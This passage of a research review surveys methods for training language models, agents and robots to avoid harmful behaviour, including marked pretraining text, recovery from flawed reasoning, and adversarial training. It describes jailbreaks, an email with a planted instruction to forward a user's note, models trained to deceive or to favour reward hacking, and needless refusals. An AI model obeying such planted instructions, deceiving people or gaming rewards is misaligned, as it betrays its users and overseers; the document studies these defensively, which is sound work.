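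The team lowered the rate further, to about 8%, by inserting a special warning token at random places in harmful pretraining text and then using the token to filter the finished model's answers. As the model wrote, a search program compared several possible continuations and repeatedly discarded the half most likely, by the model's own predictions, to lead to the token. When the team introduced the token only during fine-tuning, the rate was about 30%, so the model seems to have needed the marked examples during pretraining.

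Korbak, Shi and colleagues marked pretraining text earlier, in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023). They put a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence or line, depending on an automatic score, and prompted the model with the "good" marker when generating text. In the tests of toxicity and private information, they also set the probability of both markers to zero, so the model could not write "bad" and then produce bad text. Enkhbayar's model had no such restriction, and it wrote its own warning labels before insecure code.

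*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* applied marking to accounts of AI misbehaviour. The team trained a 120-billion-parameter model on about 300 million tokens of documents describing AIs that gave dangerous advice or deceived people only in a special mode, named by an invented token. Researchers' comments in the documents attributed the behaviour to that mode. The team then fine-tuned the model on dangerous advice with the invented token in the prompt. Without that token, the model gave misaligned answers on broader tests 17% of the time, compared with 41% for a model that had the same fine-tuning but had not been trained on the documents. The benefit did not appear reliably in models of 30 and 550 billion parameters, and inoculation prompting, which needs no special documents, worked at least as well.

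### Removing harmful text

The case for removing text from training data is strongest when the text contains dangerous technical knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) presents this filtering as a safeguard for models that anyone can download and retrain. More fine-tuning may remove a refusal that a model learned in fine-tuning, but that won't expose instructions for making a weapon if the model never learned them.

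Conduct is different, because a model has to recognise a harmful request to refuse it. That may be why Maini's safe-text model did worse than the one trained on raw text. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, found the same with similar models. Before any fine-tuning, the model trained only on safe text was the least safe under ordinary use. The safest models trained on safe text for the first 20% or 60% of pretraining, after which rewritten harmful text and refusals were added. With the warning-token search, however, it was best to include the marked text from the start.

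Removing text about AI lowered the misalignment score of Tice's filtered model, which seems to contradict this, but the two studies filtered different material. Tice and colleagues removed descriptions of one kind of character, while Maini and colleagues removed harmful subjects in general, including those in the test requests. The advantage of Tice's filter also shrank to 4 points after fine-tuning. When accounts of good behaviour were included throughout pretraining, filtering brought no further gain on the article questions (16% with filtering and 13% without). On this evidence, a developer who can add good examples has little reason to search billions of pages for accounts of bad AI behaviour.

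### Distance, stage and size

How closely the test resembles the documents explains more of the disagreement than any other factor. OpenAI's three models differed on questions similar to the documents but hardly at all on agent tasks, and each model's size and training stayed the same across those tests. Tice's team tested its models on the questions it had used to generate the documents, and even the textbook questions had the same two-choice format.

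A related experiment shows that documents can have only a weak effect on cases that later training leaves out. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) trained models on documents about clerks who assign crews to trading ships according to a charter with seven rules. Fine-tuning then demonstrated five of the rules. The 110-billion-parameter model followed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model trained without the documents. The gain shrank when the documents described those two rules without worked examples.

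A model's answers in a test can also differ from its behaviour. Jose and Stastny trained a 70-billion-parameter model on about 56,000 documents presenting reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws in training. The model then spoke favourably of reward hacking, even when challenged. But after it learned to cheat in reinforcement learning, it became more misaligned than models that had not been trained on the documents. They suspect that the documents had strengthened the link between cheating and misbehaviour. Tice's multiple-choice questions could miss an effect like this.

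The stage of training also matters, but it can't by itself explain why the two main studies got different results. OpenAI added its documents late, and late accounts of misbehaviour did the most lasting harm in Tice's experiment, so if only stage mattered, OpenAI's model should have behaved worse. The kind of training that followed is a better explanation. Tice's models had imitation and preference training, whereas OpenAI's also had extensive reinforcement learning. When Baines and colleagues replaced imitation with reinforcement learning in a version of their experiment, the effect of the documents fell from 34% to 8%. Even within imitation training, changing 2% of the examples to favour profit over the charter cut charter-following from 90% to 13%, although the model still endorsed the charter in conversation.

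Some researchers expect values to last longer if a model learns them from the start. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes adding first-person reflections on values to about 10% of pretraining documents for this reason. Tice's results modestly support this expectation, since good accounts worked slightly better after fine-tuning when they were added throughout pretraining than when they were added at the very end. Neither Tice nor OpenAI tested whether the effects of early documents last through long reinforcement learning.

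Model size is the least convincing explanation. OpenAI's model differed from Tice's in pretraining and later training as well as size. Baines and colleagues found that small amounts of conflicting data overrode the documents in models from 12 to 110 billion parameters, and the invented-token method worked at 120 billion parameters but not reliably at 30 or 550 billion. To measure the effect of size, researchers would have to give models of several sizes the same documents and later training, then test each on both questions like those in the documents and realistic agent tasks.

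## Experiments that penalise, contrast or repair failures

Pretraining on accounts of misbehaviour gives a model no signal that the misbehaviour is bad. Researchers have supplied that signal by penalising failures, pairing them with better answers, or starting the model partway through a failure and rewarding it for recovering. Most of these methods also add correct answers or a program that checks the model's work, so an improvement doesn't by itself show that the failures helped.

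### Training on wrong answers alone

Zhu and colleagues had two models write eight answers to each of 7,500 mathematics problems, and a program marked each answer right or wrong. They trained one copy of each model only on its wrong answers, with a penalty for each, and another copy only on its right answers, with a reward for each.

Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 63.2% of new problems from the same collection at the first attempt. Training with rewards alone raised this to 74.1%. Training with penalties alone raised it to 75.7%, almost as high as the 76.6% reached by the better of two standard methods that use both.

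The two copies differed more when they had many tries. Given 256 tries, the untrained model solved 96.9% of the problems at least once. The copy trained on penalties matched that, but the copy trained on rewards solved only 91.2%, because its answers had become less varied. On AIME 2025, a harder competition with only 30 problems, training on penalties raised the score for 256 tries from 46.7% to 53.3%, a gain of two problems.

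Performance fell after hundreds of steps of penalty-only training. Including right answers at a tenth of their normal weight prevented the decline, and first-attempt accuracy reached 76.6%. Even a small weight on right answers seems to keep training stable.

The model in this experiment clearly learned from its failures, since the training contained no right answers. But it could already solve nearly every problem within 256 tries before this training, and theory predicts that penalties work well when good alternatives are already fairly likely. The test problems also resembled the training problems, and a program could mark all of them. An agent that meets a hazard absent from its training may be unlikely to choose any safe action, and its developer may have no program that can recognise a bad choice.

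### Preference pairs that weakened refusals

Training on contrasts can make a model less safe even when safety is the developer's only goal. In 2024, Razin and colleagues used DPO to try to make two chat models refuse harmful requests more often. Afterwards, Gemma-2B-IT refused 54.8% of the training requests, down from 80.5%, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 33.4%, down from 74.4%. Refusals fell by similar amounts on new requests. The researchers didn't train the models to stay helpful, so a trade-off between safety and helpfulness can't explain the drop.

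The cause was likelihood displacement, in which the good answer becomes less probable during training, as DPO's loss permits. The models already refused most requests, so both answers were refusals in more than 70% of the pairs. Training lowered the probability of one refusal to favour a very similar one, and some of that probability moved to compliance. Most of these "failures" were only slightly worse refusals, so the pairs rarely contrasted a safe answer with an unsafe one.

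The recovery methods described next avoid this problem because they use reinforcement learning and score each attempt separately. Two safe refusals of the same harmful request then earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't penalise either.

### Starting inside flawed reasoning

Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, and a bad start often leads to a bad answer. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) began larger models' reasoning with the first 200 words of reasoning from a small, unsafe model. This reduced the share of harmful requests that a 32-billion-parameter model answered safely from 72% to 35%.

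Their method, RECAP, turns this weakness into an exercise:

1. A model with weak safeguards starts reasoning about how to fulfil a harmful request. For a harmless request that merely sounds dangerous, a model that refuses too readily supplies the reasoning instead.
2. The developer inserts the first 500 words into the reasoning of the model in training, as if it had written them.
3. The model continues from there and writes a final answer. It does this several times for each request.
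4. A scorer grades only the final answer. To score well, the model has to abandon the inserted reasoning.
5. Training adjusts the probabilities only of the words that the model wrote itself, so it does not learn to produce the inserted passage.

The training set had 5,000 items: 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless ones that sound dangerous, and 3,000 mathematics problems. About half of the harmful and harmless requests came with flawed reasoning, but none of the mathematics problems did. For comparison, Peng and colleagues trained another copy of the model with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same 5,000 items, without the flawed reasoning.

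The table shows results for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Results are averaged over three runs, except in the code-completion row, where the paper doesn't give the number of runs. WildJailbreak and Fortress consist of jailbreaks, which are harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards. The last row is a helpfulness score, and all other figures are percentages of safe answers.

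| Test | Before training | Ordinary reinforcement learning | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 57.8 | 96.8 | 99.7 |
| The same requests with flawed reasoning inserted | 45.1 | 79.2 | 98.7 |
| WildJailbreak | 24.4 | 72.9 | 88.8 |
| Fortress | 60.8 | 68.9 | 86.8 |
| Requests disguised as code completion | 29.8 | 63.1 | 84.8 |
| Harmless requests that sound dangerous | 90.4 | 78.0 | 91.9 |

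The second row mostly repeats the training exercise, with flawed reasoning from a different model. The jailbreak results are more informative, because those tests inserted no reasoning and the model still did much better than after ordinary reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning also made this model less helpful with harmless requests (last row). RECAP did not, probably because it also made the model practise overriding excessive caution. A larger model, with 14 billion parameters, did not become less helpful under either method.

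RECAP also made the model more resistant to repeated attacks. Peng and colleagues inserted the flawed reasoning three times, telling the model to start afresh before each repeat. The model with ordinary training gave safe answers to 69.7% of requests, and the RECAP model to 97.4%.

Both copies trained on the same requests, so extra data can't explain the advantage. The team also tried replacing the inserted unsafe reasoning with safe reasoning on the same harmful requests. The resulting model was less safe than one trained with nothing inserted, so the inserted reasoning had to be unsafe to help.

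But wrong reasoning also makes the exercise harder. A model that starts from safe reasoning can earn the reward by continuing it, and the training algorithm discards any request on which every attempt succeeds. The benefit may therefore come more from the difficulty than from the failure itself. The same doubt applies to the course on reading CT scans. Training on disguised requests with no flawed reasoning would also make the exercise hard, but this comparison did not include it.

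More exposure to failure sometimes made results worse. The model was less safe when every harmful request in training came with flawed reasoning than when only some did, apparently because it had too little practice at starting well. Raising the share of harmful requests with flawed reasoning also made the model refuse more harmless requests. Passages of 700 words worked less well than passages of 500.

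The tests changed how users asked for harmful help, but the hazard was still a user asking for it. Peng and colleagues did not test whether the model would recognise a category of harm that had been left out of training. Their results show strong analogical transfer to new disguises, but not whether adaptive transfer occurs.

### Practising on the model's own unsafe reasoning

RECAP uses flawed reasoning from another model, which may fail in different ways from the model being trained. *Self-ReSET* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead collected failures from the model being trained.

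In this method, a guard model labels each token of the model's reasoning as safe or unsafe. If two consecutive tokens are unsafe, the program stores the reasoning up to the point where it first turned unsafe. The model later restarts from the stored passage and earns a reward if its final answer is safe and, for a harmless request, also helpful. The store holds only 256 passages and drops the oldest first, so the restarts reflect the model's current mistakes. The program doesn't store failures from these restarts, so errors don't build on one another.

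The training set had 1,500 harmful and 1,500 harmless requests, none of them disguised. Zhang and colleagues compared the method with ordinary reinforcement learning and with their own implementation of RECAP, whose original code was not yet public. The table gives the percentage of safe answers on WildJailbreak.

| Model | Before training | Ordinary reinforcement learning | RECAP (borrowed failures) | Self-ReSET (own failures) |
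|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 48.1 | 70.5 | 74.9 | 91.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 48.8 | 87.8 | 93.0 | 94.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.0 | 82.8 | 80.2 | 95.1 |

The ranking was the same on Fortress, where Qwen3-8B scored 77.2% with Self-ReSET and 62.5% with RECAP. Needless refusals rose only slightly in Qwen3-8B, which answered 96.4% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, down from 98.8% before training. The other two models answered more of these requests than before.

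These results also make the benefit of borrowed failures less certain. On WildJailbreak, Peng and colleagues found that RECAP beat ordinary reinforcement learning by 16 points on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Zhang and colleagues found an advantage of only 5 points on the same model, and on Qwen3-8B RECAP did slightly worse than ordinary training. Their version of RECAP may differ from the original in ways that affected the results. Their ordinary training was also more effective, which left less room for RECAP to improve on it.

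All three models did better when trained on their own failures, as in Self-ReSET, than on another model's, as in RECAP. The theory behind DAgger would suggest this result, but the methods also differ in other ways. Self-ReSET cuts each passage at the first sign of trouble and renews its passages throughout training, while RECAP inserts 500 words. A fairer test would fill Self-ReSET's store with another model's failures, cut at the same point and renewed at the same rate.

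The models remained much less likely to reach a safe answer when Zhang and colleagues made each one continue from the end of a complete passage of its own unsafe reasoning. After Self-ReSET, the Qwen-7B model reached a safe answer 39.7% of the time, compared with 11.5% after ordinary reinforcement learning. Qwen3-8B, also after Self-ReSET, reached a safe answer 81.1% of the time.

A harder test, H-CoT, gradually introduces a harmful aim into reasoning that looks innocent. Self-ReSET raised the share of safe answers to 23.5% for the Qwen-7B model and 37.0% for the Llama model, while no other method exceeded 10.5%. This is a real gain on an unfamiliar kind of failure, but both models still failed most of the time. The guard may be partly responsible, because it missed about 35% of the passages that GPT-4o judged unsafe, and a model can't practise recovering from failures the guard doesn't flag.

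RECAP and Self-ReSET both deal with mistakes that are still easy to reverse, because a model that corrects itself in its reasoning hasn't yet given anyone dangerous instructions. Success in such cases is little evidence of how an agent would act after sending a confidential email.

### Repairing an agent's failed runs

*On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (Yin, Li and Wang, 2026) studies agents that use tools. In one example, a user asks an agent to add the flight arrival time from a travel coordinator's email to a note. The email ends with a planted instruction to forward the note to an outside address. The agent prepares to forward the note and never adds the arrival time. Refusing the whole task would have prevented the leak but still left the note without the arrival time.

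The FATE method first runs the agent on a set of training tasks and scores each run on whether it was secure, did the user's task, avoided needless refusal and used its tools properly. For each failed run, the same model receives the task, its own run and the scores, and writes eight repaired runs. A program then resets the simulated environment, carries out each repaired run and scores it.

FATE then discards repairs that fall below minimum scores for usefulness, needless refusal or tool use. It also discards any repair if another scores at least as well on every measure and better on at least one. It selects about 2,000 balanced repairs per round from the rest. The model learns to imitate these and is then trained by reinforcement learning based on the same four scores. The main experiments repeated the cycle twice.

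The tests used new tasks from the same two collections as the training tasks, AgentDojo and AgentHarm. AgentDojo tasks include hostile instructions planted in material that the agent reads, and AgentHarm tasks are requests for the agent to do harmful things. The table shows percentages for Qwen3-8B, including results for several simpler ways of using the failures.

| Training | Planted instructions followed | User's task completed under attack | Harmful requests carried out |
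|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2 | 13.2 | 71.9 |
| Longer training without repairs | 78.1 | 15.4 | 67.2 |
| Imitation of the failed runs | 83.4 | 10.8 | 75.0 |
| Own repairs, unchecked | 62.1 | 28.1 | 28.1 |
| Own repairs, chosen for security alone | 55.2 | 28.6 | 14.1 |
| Repairs by a stronger model | 56.8 | 34.4 | 17.2 |
| FATE | 54.0 | 39.2 | 12.5 |

Imitating the failed runs made the agent slightly worse, while imitating repairs of those runs made it much better, even when the repairs were not checked. Choosing repairs for security alone gave almost the same protection as FATE, but the agent completed fewer of the users' tasks. FATE made the agent safer without increasing needless refusals, which fell from 10.4% to 8.2%, and the agent completed 83.6% of ordinary tasks, up from 74.2%.

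The model's own repairs worked slightly better than a stronger model's, possibly because they are closer to what the model would do anyway. Nearly all the AgentHarm percentages are multiples of 1/64, which suggests a test of about 64 tasks. If so, the difference between 12.5% and 17.2% is three tasks, which is too few to establish that the model's own repairs are better.

FATE cut successful attacks by 33.5% and harmful compliance by 82.6% relative to the untrained model, not relative to strong baselines as the paper's abstract states. Attacks succeeded 54.0% of the time with FATE, only slightly less than the 55.2% with the best competing method, a filter that screens the untrained agent's tools. FATE had a larger lead on harmful requests, where the best competing method was Reflexion, in which the agent writes notes on its past failures and rereads them without any retraining. The agent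 using Reflexion still carried out 28.1% of the harmful requests.

It is unclear how much the failed runs contributed. Yin and colleagues did not compare training on repairs with training on the best of the agent's fresh attempts at the same tasks, scored the same way. If repairs still did better in that comparison, the agent would have gained something from seeing what went wrong. Without it, the gain may come from the correct runs and the checking program, with the failures mainly used to pick out tasks the agent needed to practise.

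FATE starts each repair from the original state, before the failed run did any damage. The agent learns to do the task properly the first time, but not what to do after it has forwarded the note, so this isn't recovery training in the strict sense. The method also needs an environment that a program can reset, which is easy in a simulation and often impossible with a real mailbox or bank account.

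The held-out tasks contained familiar hazards in new settings. Improvement on them is still useful, because Slutzky's team found that safe behaviour carries over to new tasks less well than competence does. For a test further from the training data, Yin and colleagues used ATBench, a collection of other agents' runs that FATE never trained on. The trained model correctly classified 77.8% of the runs as safe or unsafe, compared with 73.7% for GPT-5.4. But the paper gives no ATBench score for Qwen3-8B before training, so the result doesn't show how much FATE improved the model. Recognising danger in another agent's run is also a different skill from avoiding danger in one's own.

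### Practice on harmless traps

Nobody can collect examples of failures that nobody has thought of, so it would be valuable if training on harmless mistakes made a model more careful in general. In *Beyond Routine Compliance*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this at Huawei with 72,000 trick questions from a Chinese online forum, which they call "cunning data". They illustrate the idea by asking whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. A model may recommend walking because the distance is short, even though the car has to get there too.

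The training uses two copies of the same model. One copy answers each question without help. The other stays frozen and has a note explaining the trap and the correct answer. At every token of the first copy's answer, training moves that copy's probabilities towards those of the frozen copy. This corrects the model on its own attempts, including its mistakes, somewhat as in DAgger.

Some copies were then given ordinary safety training on 5,076 examples with no jailbreaks. Half were harmful requests and half were harmless requests on sensitive subjects. The table shows the percentage of Qwen3-8B's answers that were unsafe or controversial on three jailbreak tests, and its refusals of harmless requests.

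| Training | Strata-Sword | WildJailbreak | SafeDialBench | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 77.0 | 65.0 | 4.0 |
| Trick questions | 30.5 | 47.0 | 59.0 | 2.0 |
| Safety examples | 23.3 | 65.0 | 59.0 | 6.0 |
| Trick questions, then safety examples | 14.2 | 41.0 | 50.0 | 8.0 |

Training on trick questions alone reduced unsafe answers by 9.2 percentage points, averaged over three models and these three tests. Models that trained on them before the safety examples gave 12.0 points fewer unsafe answers than models that trained on the safety examples alone. However, they refused 0.8 to 2 points more of the harmless requests. Training on trick questions alone also lowered two models' scores on HumanEval, a programming test, by 4.9 and 6.7 points.

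The added benefit was smaller with a stronger safety method, which trains a model to check whether answers are safe and then applies reinforcement learning. Starting from the trick questions cut the average rate of unsafe answers from 17.4% to 15.1%, but the rate rose in two of the nine comparisons. Wang and colleagues trained each version only once, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

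The experiment can't show that the traps caused the improvement. No model was trained the same way on 72,000 ordinary questions, so the benefit could come from the two-copy method or from the extra practice at reasoning. Wang and colleagues also labelled 681 of the trick questions as safety-related, but did not repeat the training without those questions. That is less than 1% of the set, but more than a quarter of the number of harmful requests in the later safety training. Some of the notes for the frozen copy may also have contained safety guidance.

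Wang and colleagues expected the trick questions to teach models to see through misleading wording. They tested this by having another model judge the written reasoning about disguised harmful requests. After safety training, models trained with and without the trick questions worked out what the user really wanted at rates within 2 points of each other. But the share of cases in which a safety rule stopped the reasoning before it turned to harmful planning was 14 to 16 points higher in models that had trained on the trick questions. The main change was therefore in whether the model responded to the danger. Training on the trick questions may still have caused that change, but the proposed explanation does not fit it well.

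The paper also gives a mathematical account of when such training should transfer. In a simplified linear model, a disguise changes the wording of a request but not its meaning. The average amount $D$ by which the disguise shifts the model's internal representation then satisfies

$$D \le \rho\left[\frac{\cos\alpha}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{\mathcal{E}}{\mu}} + L\sin\alpha\right].$$

Here $\rho$ is the size of the change in wording, and $\alpha$ is the angle between that change and the kinds of change that training covered. $\mathcal{E}$ is the error left after training, and $\kappa$ and $\mu$ measure how varied the training questions were in wording and meaning. $L$ is the model's sensitivity to kinds of wording that training did not cover. If training fully covered the change in wording, $\alpha$ is zero and the bound shrinks as the training error falls. If training covered none of it, $\alpha$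 is 90 degrees and the bound is $\rho L$, so lowering the training error does not reduce it.

Wang and colleagues did not measure these angles, so nobody knows how new the test disguises were in this sense. The models trained on trick questions, such as one about a car wash, and were tested on jailbreaks. That is a much larger change of subject than the one between training and testing in RECAP, Self-ReSET and FATE. But the hazard was not new to the models, which already answered many harmful requests safely before this training.

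## Adversarial training and simulated accidents, tested on hazards left out of training

The trick questions helped models resist jailbreaks even though none of the questions was a jailbreak. Adversarial training instead searches for failures directly. The search can find thousands of failures that nobody would have thought to write down, but only of the kind it is designed to find.

### The loop for images

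Researchers developed the method for image classifiers, which label pictures. One round goes as follows:

1. A program takes a training image that the classifier gets right, such as a photo of a cat.
2. It calculates how changing each pixel's brightness would affect the loss, and moves every pixel slightly in the direction that raises it.
3. It repeats this several times but keeps every pixel close to its original value, so a person still sees the same cat.
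4. The classifier trains on the altered image with the correct label, "cat".
5. The program searches again, because the old alterations may not fool the updated classifier.

This is the min-max contest from learning theory, and the limit on each pixel defines the allowed disturbances. In 2017, Madry and colleagues at MIT showed that the loop made classifiers much harder to fool with changes inside the limit. Protection against other changes was uneven. A classifier trained against faint changes to every pixel could still fail if someone rotated the picture slightly or changed a few pixels a lot.

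A toy classifier shows how this can happen. Suppose it multiplies each pixel's brightness (0 for black, 1 for white) by a weight, adds up the results, and answers "cat" if the total is above zero. Two versions both give a certain cat photo a total of 0.2. Version A has 10,000 nonzero weights of size 0.001, and version B has 100 of size 0.05. An attacker who shifts every pixel by 0.03 can lower A's total by 0.03 × 10,000 × 0.001 = 0.3, which fools it, but B's total by only 0.15. Training against faint changes therefore favours B. But an attacker who flips ten pixels between black and white lowers A's total by at most 0.01 and B's by as much as 0.5, so the training has selected the version that is more vulnerable to this second attack.

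### The loop for language models

Text consists of separate tokens, so a program can't change a sentence by a tiny amount as it can a pixel. The attacker is usually a program that tries replacement tokens, or a second language model that rewrites a harmful request and adjusts it based on the target model's replies. A judge, often another model, decides whether the target complied. The developer pairs each successful attack with a refusal, trains the target on these pairs, and runs the attacker again. The training set also needs harmless requests with helpful answers, because otherwise the target could reduce its loss by refusing everything.

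Although a developer can define the set of disturbances to an image, nobody can write a definition that covers every way of disguising a request. The practical question is whether training on some kinds of attack protects against others. Researchers can test this by leaving whole families of attack out of training.

### Does a model need to see attacks?

Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ATTENTIONSWITCH*, ran this test on five chat models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. Their defence leaves the model's parameters unchanged and instead learns to multiply the output of some attention heads by a factor between one fifth and five while the model reads a request. Attention heads are the components that carry information between positions in a text. The team collected its attacks once and did not search again after training, so this is a single round of the loop.

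The main version trained on 30 examples. Fifteen were harmless requests with the model's own answers, and fifteen were harmful requests with refusals in the model's own style. Of the harmful requests, five were plain, five were jailbreaks written by people, and five included text found by a search program. Other versions used fifteen harmful requests of a single kind. The test had nine categories (plain requests and eight kinds of attack), with 235 new requests in each.

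The table shows averages over the five models, as percentages.

| Harmful requests in training | All nine categories rejected | Jailbreaks by people rejected | Rewrites by a second model rejected | Ordinary requests answered | Harmless requests that sound dangerous refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 71.2 | 57.2 | 48.9 | 99.1 | 8.6 |
| 15 plain | 96.4 | 94.4 | 93.8 | 98.5 | 10.3 |
| 5 plain, 5 by people, 5 by search | 96.6 | 88.7 | 92.3 | 97.7 | 10.1 |
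| 15 by people | 98.3 | 98.9 | 98.5 | 97.0 | 11.1 |
| 15 by search | 97.2 | 93.7 | 92.3 | 98.0 | 11.4 |

Training on fifteen plain requests protected the models almost exactly as well as training on the mixture, although none of the eight kinds of attack appeared in that training. The models trained on plain requests also rejected more of the human-written jailbreaks than models trained on five of those jailbreaks. With so few examples, that difference may depend on which five the team picked.

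The protection probably carried over because the attacks disguise the same kinds of harmful request. Before this training, the models already rejected about 90% of the plain requests, so they could mostly recognise the danger. The defence seems to have strengthened the connection between recognising it and refusing, which helped when the wording changed.

These results weaken the case for collecting attacks, but they don't show that a model can do without failure examples. A plain harmful request is also a failure example, since it invites a harmful act, and every version trained on fifteen of them. Attacks also helped in one case, where fifteen human-written jailbreaks cut the share of harmful requests that got through from 3.6% to 1.7%. All five models improved, but helpful answers to ordinary requests became slightly less common.

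Obidov and colleagues also did not deliberately leave any kind of harm, such as fraud, out of training. With only fifteen harmful requests, the training probably missed some of the subjects in the test anyway, but they did not report results by subject.

The defence was weaker against attackers who could study it. When two of the attack programs searched the defended models themselves for weaknesses, the models trained on plain requests rejected 85.2% of attempts, compared with 94.7% of fixed attacks of the same two kinds. The failure rate therefore roughly tripled, from 5.3% to 14.8%. Attack examples might be worth adding at this point, because a second round of training could include the newly found attacks.

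Standard fine-tuning on the same mixed set of 30 examples gave a much worse result. It raised rejections to 96.1%, but the models then answered only 24.6% of ordinary requests, and four of the five became almost useless. ASGuard, an earlier defence that rescales attention heads by the same amounts for every request, reached only 79.5% rejections. Transfer therefore depended at least as much on the training method as on the choice of attacks.

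### From chats to agents' logs

A hazard can also appear in an unfamiliar format. A guard model, which flags danger in another model's inputs or actions, may recognise a request for private data in a chat but miss a leak of the same data in the log of an agent's actions. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) tried to fix this in a small guard model with 0.6 billion parameters.

The researchers took 1,000 cases from public safety datasets and had a language model rewrite them in other formats. A case could appear as a user's request, an assistant's answer, a longer conversation, one agent's log, or the log of several agents working together. The guard learned to classify every version as safe or unsafe. A second part of the training moved the guard's internal representations of the same case closer together and those of different cases farther apart, so that its classifications would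 depend less on format.

The table gives F1 scores out of 100, which combine the share of unsafe cases the guard catches with the share of its warnings that are correct.

| Guard | Agents' logs (ATBench) | Agents under written policies (PolicyGuardBench) | User-defined policies (DynaBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.8 | 4.3 | 56.7 |
| Trained only to classify the new data | 46.7 | 55.0 | 65.5 |
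| Full method | 66.4 | 64.8 | 74.9 |

The full method raised the average by 45 points, and the guard lost almost nothing on ordinary chat tests. About 32 of those points came from training on the cases in several formats, including agents' logs, so ATBench was new only in its log layout and its particular cases. Removing the agent logs from training was especially damaging. The guard had learned to handle a new layout of a familiar format, which is useful but closer to analogical than to adaptive transfer. Pham and colleagues do not claim that the guard is robust to new domains of harm.

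F1 can also overstate the performance of a guard that raises too many alarms. If half the cases in a test are unsafe, a guard that flags everything scores 66.7. The original guard missed most of the unsafe logs, so the gains over it are real, but scores in the sixties don't show that the new guard separates safe from unsafe behaviour well.

The guard's confidence may be more useful for unseen hazards. Pham and colleagues penalised the guard when it was more confident about one version of a case than its answers to the other versions justified. On ATBench, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 7.9 percentage points with this penalty and 26.4 without it. A developer could send the cases the guard is unsure of to a person, even if the guard hasn't seen the hazard before.

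### Practising accidents in simulation

A robot or self-driving car can crash thousands of times in a simulator without hurting anyone. This is the closest machine equivalent of an emergency drill. Developers can disturb the simulated machine with pushes, slippery surfaces or sensor errors, penalise it for collisions, and start it in a bad position and show it how to recover.

Researchers at Waymo, a self-driving car company, combined several of these methods in 2018 in a driving network called ChauffeurNet. Imitating 30 million examples of expert driving had not been enough, because experts rarely show how to recover from mistakes. The researchers therefore shifted the recorded car off its path and trained the network to steer back. They also added penalties for collisions and for leaving the road. They gave the shifted examples less weight in training than real ones so that the network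 would not learn to drift. A similar concern arises in pilot training, where practicing stalls might teach pilots to ignore alarms.

Training with varied disturbances can help a system handle some faults it never trained on. In 2019, OpenAI trained a robot hand in simulation to turn a Rubik's Cube, while a program kept changing properties such as friction and the cube's size. The researchers then put a rubber glove on the real hand, tied two of its fingers together and poked the cube with a toy giraffe. The hand had not trained with any of these disturbances but still made most of the moves, though it performed less well than usual.

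That looks better than the Delft result, where pilots who had varied drills showed no measurable gain on a different kind of fault from those they had practised, but a glove and tied fingers both change how the fingers move the cube, much as the simulator's variations did. A camera that gives the wrong position for the cube would be a closer match to the pilots' faulty airspeed indicator. The study by Slutzky's team doesn't show whether training helps with new kinds of fault either, because its simulated drone was never tested on one.

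These machines also had a clear, harmless task, and they only had to keep going when disturbances made it harder. Many accidents happen because the task itself is dangerous, and a machine that is good at persisting may then do more harm.

### Robots that saw only safe tasks

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *HAZARDARENA*, tested robot-control models whose training contained no dangerous tasks. The models turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The simulator pairs each dangerous task with a safe one that needs nearly the same movements. For example, inserting a fork into a power strip is paired with inserting an object into a harmless slot.

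Four models were trained on 1,000 demonstrations of ten safe tasks, each of which had a dangerous counterpart that was left out of training. As the models got better at the safe tasks, they also got better at the dangerous ones. Early in training, the strongest model, π0, never put a harmful object such as a battery into a drink, but by the end it did so in 34% of attempts. Across all ten pairs, its final success rate was 36% on the safe tasks and 33% on the dangerous ones.

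Low completion rates can make such a robot look safer than it is, because a robot that drops the fork on its way to the socket has not refused the task. The researchers also counted how often the robot reached the point just before the damage. π0 reached that point in 61% of the dangerous attempts. Counting only completed accidents would have missed nearly half of those attempts.

The robots had learned to follow instructions with their arms, but they hadn't become more willing to do harm in any meaningful sense. The demonstrations didn't distinguish permitted instructions from forbidden ones. Although training left out failures and never showed the robots dangerous acts, they still learned how to perform them.

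Chen's team then added an equal number of demonstrations in which the robot received a dangerous instruction, moved towards the object, and returned to its resting position before any harm was possible. The simulator generated these failure examples automatically, and each ends with a safe step. The table gives percentages, with results for the physical robot in the last two rows.

| Model and setting | Training | Safe tasks completed | Dangerous tasks completed | Dangerous tasks taken to the brink |
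|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Adapter, simulated | Safe tasks only | 25 | 22 | 44 |
| VLA-Adapter, simulated | With refusals | 26 | 1 | 3 |
| π0, simulated | Safe tasks only | 36 | 33 | 61 |
| π0, simulated | With refusals | 36 | 4 | 6 |
| π0, real arm | Safe tasks only | 46.0 | 39.6 | – |
| π0, real arm | With refusals | 47.4 | 0.4 | – |

After training on safe tasks alone, the real robot arm carried out the dangerous version of a handover to a baby, represented by a soft mannequin, in 82 of 100 trials. When its training also included refusals, it never did. Across all five dangerous tasks, the arm trained with refusals caused two simulated accidents in 500 trials, and it performed safe tasks no worse than after training on safe tasks alone.

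However, the refusal demonstrations apparently covered the same dangers as the test. The experiment shows that a robot can learn to stop before a known accident, which is valuable, but it provides little evidence about unknown ones. The remaining failures in simulation are a bad sign because they were concentrated on twins that look and sound alike, such as safe and unsafe objects to hand to a baby. Chen and colleagues conclude that the robots were partly matching surface patterns. HazardArena has 51 dangerous scenarios in seven categories, so researchers could train refusals on six categories and test them on the seventh.

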